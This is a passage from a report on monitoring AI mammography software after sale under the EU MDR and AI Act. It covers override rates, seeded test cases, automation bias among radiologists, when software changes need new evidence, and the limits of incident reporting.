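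The questionnaire also covers drift, a gradual change in the data or in the relationship between the data and the right answer. If a clinic starts inviting younger women, whose breasts tend to be denser, the software receives harder images and may miss more cancers. The catch rate could also fall, because people find those images harder too.

In its guidance on technical documentation, Team-NB distinguishes reactive data, such as complaints, from proactive data that the manufacturer seeks out. The plan should state where the data come from, how much the manufacturer needs, who analyses them and how the results feed into the risk file. For a class IIb device, the manufacturer must summarise the results at least once a year in a periodic safety update report, which the notified body typically reviews during surveillance. Team-NB wants these reports to compare the data with those from previous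 years, which would help an assessor notice a slow decline.

### Possible indicators

| Indicator | What it can show | Cost | Ethical or data-protection limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override and agreement rates | How often users differ from the software, but not who is right | Low | Logs about named radiologists are personal data |
| Reading time | Whether users still take long enough to search | Low | Staff may feel watched, and some may simply wait before clicking |
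| Errors found later | Cancers that everyone missed at the time | Expert review and a long delay | Clinics need a legal basis for linking screening and cancer records |
| Complaints | Faults that users notice | Low | People may fear blame for reporting |
| Blind second readings | What a radiologist finds without the outlines | High | A woman with a newly found cancer needs prompt recall |
| Seeded cases in routine work | Whether users catch a known error | Moderate | Staff should agree beforehand, and no test case may enter real records |

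Overrides are easy to count but also easy to misinterpret, because the reader may be wrong and the AI right. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, found that when readers disagreed with an AI system, consultants were right 45% of the time and junior residents 33%. A clinic that counted every disagreement as a caught error would therefore have been wrong more often than not.

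*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and examining changes from correct to incorrect. Version 3.0 already stores the radiologist's first opinion, so the manufacturer can count how many recalls radiologists withdraw after seeing no outline and ask the clinics what happened to those women.

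Rising agreement is hard to interpret as well. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) simulated monitoring of two chest X-ray products at two NHS trusts. At each trust, four readers accepted or rejected the AI's findings on 180 archived images over ten sessions. Agreement hardly changed at one trust, where the readers were experienced radiographers with time set aside for the sessions. At the other, where trainees fitted the sessions around clinical duties, the researchers' statistical model implies a rise from about 70% to 83%.

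The abstract says the rise suggests automation bias, but the results section qualifies this interpretation. The researchers had no confirmed diagnoses, so they could not distinguish justified trust from over-reliance, and no individual reader's trend crossed the limits they had set for chance variation.

Cancers found later give better evidence, but most of it doesn't arrive until the next screening. The four clinics in the manufacturer's surveillance plan together read 100,000 examinations a year, of which about 48 contain a visible cancer that version 3.0 leaves unmarked. With so few cases, if the true catch rate had fallen to 45%, the yearly result would still be at or above the 50% action threshold by chance in about three years out of ten.

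A blind second reading gives an answer sooner, but a random sample of 5,000 examinations would take a radiologist about 167 hours and contain only two or three unmarked cancers. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) mentions a proposal to compare a deployed model with two similar ones and look for disagreements. Second readers could start with the images that another model marks and version 3.0 does not, though they would then overlook cancers that every model misses.

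Seeded cases measure the catch rate most directly. The clinic adds archived mammograms to the normal worklist, each showing a cancer that the software misses. Airport security services test their staff in much the same way, by projecting pictures of fictional weapons onto scans of bags. If one examination in 1,000 were a seeded case, 20 radiologists each reading 5,000 a year would supply 100 results, about twice as many as the four clinics get from real unmarked cancers.

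Seeding would also make such cancers about three times as common as usual, which may keep radiologists more alert, so the measured rate might not last after the seeding stopped. The system must remove each test case before a fictional patient receives a recall letter. Radiologists should know that seeding takes place, though not when, and the hospital should promise not to use individual results to discipline them.

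### When overrides fall by half

Suppose that radiologists override the software in 6% of cases in its first year and 3% in its third. An override here means that the radiologist dismisses an outline. In between, most clinics have installed version 3.1. The sales team sees a better product, while a sceptic sees users who have stopped checking. With invented figures for 100,000 examinations, and leaving aside the few correct outlines that radiologists dismiss, both explanations fit:

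| | First year | Third year, better model | Third year, complacent users |
|---|---|---|---|
| False outlines | 6,600 | 3,300 | 6,600 |
| False outlines that radiologists dismiss | 6,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Healthy women recalled because of an outline | 600 | 300 | 3,600 |
| Override rate | 6% | 3% | 3% |

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* lists reduced override rates as a positive change in clinicians' behaviour. That is fair if clinicians override the model less because it has improved, but not if they do so because they have become complacent.

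The first thing to add to the log is the total number of outlines, because it would nearly halve with the better model but stay the same with complacent users. Recall records would also help, since the clinics would find it hard to overlook 3,000 extra recalls of healthy women.

However, the software may draw fewer outlines only because the manufacturer raised the threshold for drawing one, not because the model is better. In that case, it would also leave more cancers unmarked. Running both versions on a fixed set of images with known diagnoses would settle this. Clinics that still use version 3.0 are also a useful comparison, because a fall in overrides there cannot be due to the new model. A guide in the *ESR Essentials* series on outlining structures in scans similarly warns of possible automation bias if, with the same model, users spend less time adjusting the AI's outlines over time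 and their final outlines match the AI's more closely.

None of these data would show whether radiologists still find the cancers that the software misses. Even if the log also counted recalls for findings the software did not outline, a drop in radiologists' catch rate for these cancers from 60% to 30% would remove only about 14 recalls per 100,000 examinations, which would barely change the override rate. To measure that catch rate, the manufacturer needs later diagnoses, blind readings or seeded cases.

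### What the manufacturer and the hospital each have to do

The MDR makes the manufacturer responsible for surveillance, but the hospital has the radiologists, the images and the cancer records. From August 2028, the AI Act will give the hospital duties as a deployer. Besides assigning competent people to oversee the system, it must follow the instructions for use, monitor how the system works and inform the manufacturer where relevant. If it has reason to believe that using the system as instructed presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the manufacturer and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents immediately.

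The manufacturer has to build in logging, explain the logs and supply training. MDCG expects the manufacturer's surveillance to cover logs, feedback from deployers and interactions with other AI systems. The hospital has to make sure that new and temporary staff take the training and that the rota stays within the limit of 30 examinations an hour.

Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That minimum is too short for breast screening, where a missed cancer may surface two years later. In the NHS simulation, Luis and colleagues lost much of one trust's monitoring data because the platform kept raw data for only 30 days. Data protection law limits how long a hospital may keep personal data, so the manufacturer should specify a small record containing the software version, the output, and both opinions with their times, filed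 under a code instead of the patient's name. The researchers also processed the images inside each trust and shared only aggregated results, which would be enough for a manufacturer that needs only counts.

Current practice falls short of this. Among the 16 American and European radiologists whom Chow and colleagues interviewed in 2024, the most common monitoring method was to manually compare the AI's output with the radiologist's report. This method assumes the report is correct. If the radiologist has followed wrong advice from the AI, the two agree and the error counts as a success.

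The radiologists also described a lack of dedicated time, colleagues who recorded the AI's errors inconsistently, and slow approval for sharing data with vendors. Large institutions can do more. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a team at the Mayo Clinic that has put 17 algorithms into practice and increasingly monitors them. A small screening clinic has no such team, so the manufacturer should settle in the contract who reviews cancers found later and who pays for the review.

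### Changes that reopen the evidence

The two laws have separate tests for changes. Annex IX of the MDR requires the manufacturer to tell its notified body about planned substantial changes to its quality management system or to the range of devices that system covers. For class III devices, the manufacturer also needs approval for changes that could affect safety or performance.

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The term covers unplanned changes that affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. A change that leads users to miss more errors could therefore be substantial even if it makes the software more accurate. MDCG treats the two tests as independent, so the manufacturer has to apply both.

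Under the AI Act, changes to a device that keeps learning after sale do not count as substantial if the manufacturer planned them and described them in the file at the initial assessment. But Team-NB and IG-NB currently consider these devices certifiable only if the manufacturer keeps them safely within what it has validated.

Neither law lists the changes that require a new study of users. For the mammography software, a sensible division would be:

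| Change | Oversight evidence | Notified body |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | New reader study with cancers that the new version misses | Tell it before release |
| Higher threshold for drawing outlines | Recalculate the risk, then test readers on the newly unmarked cancers | Tell it before release |
| Outlines on screen from the start | New user test and reader study, because the main control has gone | Tell it before release and expect a new assessment |
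| Larger type for patients' names | A short check that the screen still works | Record the reasons for not telling it |
| New image viewer at a hospital | Repeat the attempts to see the outlines early | Tell it if the control fails |

A change to the threshold is the one a company is most likely to underestimate, because the threshold may be a single number in a settings file. Suppose a higher threshold halves the false outlines but raises the share of visible cancers left unmarked from 8% to 12%, which is 72 per 100,000 examinations. Even if radiologists still caught 60% of those 72, they would miss about 29, which is above the manufacturer's limit of 24.

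### Incidents involving over-reliance

Published accounts of patients harmed in this way are scarce. *A European artificial intelligence sovereignty agenda for healthcare* (Felländer-Tsai, Loutfi and colleagues, 2026) describes an elderly patient with a painful shoulder after a fall. An AI system identified a fracture of the upper arm. The radiologist confirmed it but did not mention that the shoulder was also dislocated. An emergency physician inexperienced in reading X-rays trusted the report, and an orthopaedic surgeon who heard only about the fracture advised a check-up in two weeks. New X-rays then showed the dislocation, which had already been visible on the first ones. The patient was left with a torn rotator cuff and severely reduced movement.

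The article attributes the error to anchoring bias, in which a first finding shapes later judgments. This is plausible, though a single case cannot show that the radiologist would have noticed the dislocation without the AI. Most surveillance would also have missed the case. The AI's finding was correct and the radiologist agreed with it, so an override log would have contained nothing unusual.

Other recent evidence is less specific. *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* reports interviews about cancer care in which a few participants had noticed automation bias in colleagues, and one said that some reviewers "just buy the AI's decision". The American safety organisation ECRI surveyed 124 people responsible for quality, safety, risk and compliance, and 9% reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected care, according to AuntMinnie's *ECRI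 expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care*. The survey figure does not measure how many of those errors a clinician missed when checking the AI's output.

Incident systems are poorly suited to finding such cases. The MDR defines an incident mainly as a malfunction or a deterioration in the device's performance, although it also includes use errors due to ergonomic features and inadequate information from the manufacturer. According to its instructions, version 3.0 leaves about 8 in 100 visible cancers unmarked, so one unmarked cancer is not obviously a malfunction. If the radiologist also overlooks it, the clinic will probably treat the miss as an ordinary human mistake. It would report the case only if somebody suspected that the software had contributed.

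American data have the same gap. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports to the FDA about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, and 91% of the reports concerned malfunctions. The FDA database does not track operator errors or how human factors and the AI interact.

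In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*, Taylor (2025) found very few reports in Pennsylvania's incident database in which AI had caused or contributed to an event. In most of the sample, AI had helped to detect or prevent a problem. But the state's Patient Safety Authority (2025) warns that staff may not mention AI in a report, may not know they were using it, or may follow a wrong recommendation that nobody identifies until much later. England's safety investigators have similar doubts about whether reporting routes for AI incidents are mature enough, according to HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026), though their investigation concerns software that writes clinical notes.

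A manufacturer can improve its own reports with little effort. When a clinic reports a late diagnosis, the manufacturer could use the form to ask what the software displayed, whether the radiologist had recorded an opinion beforehand and whether she then changed it. In the shoulder case, the answers would at least have shown whether the radiologist examined the image before learning of the fracture.
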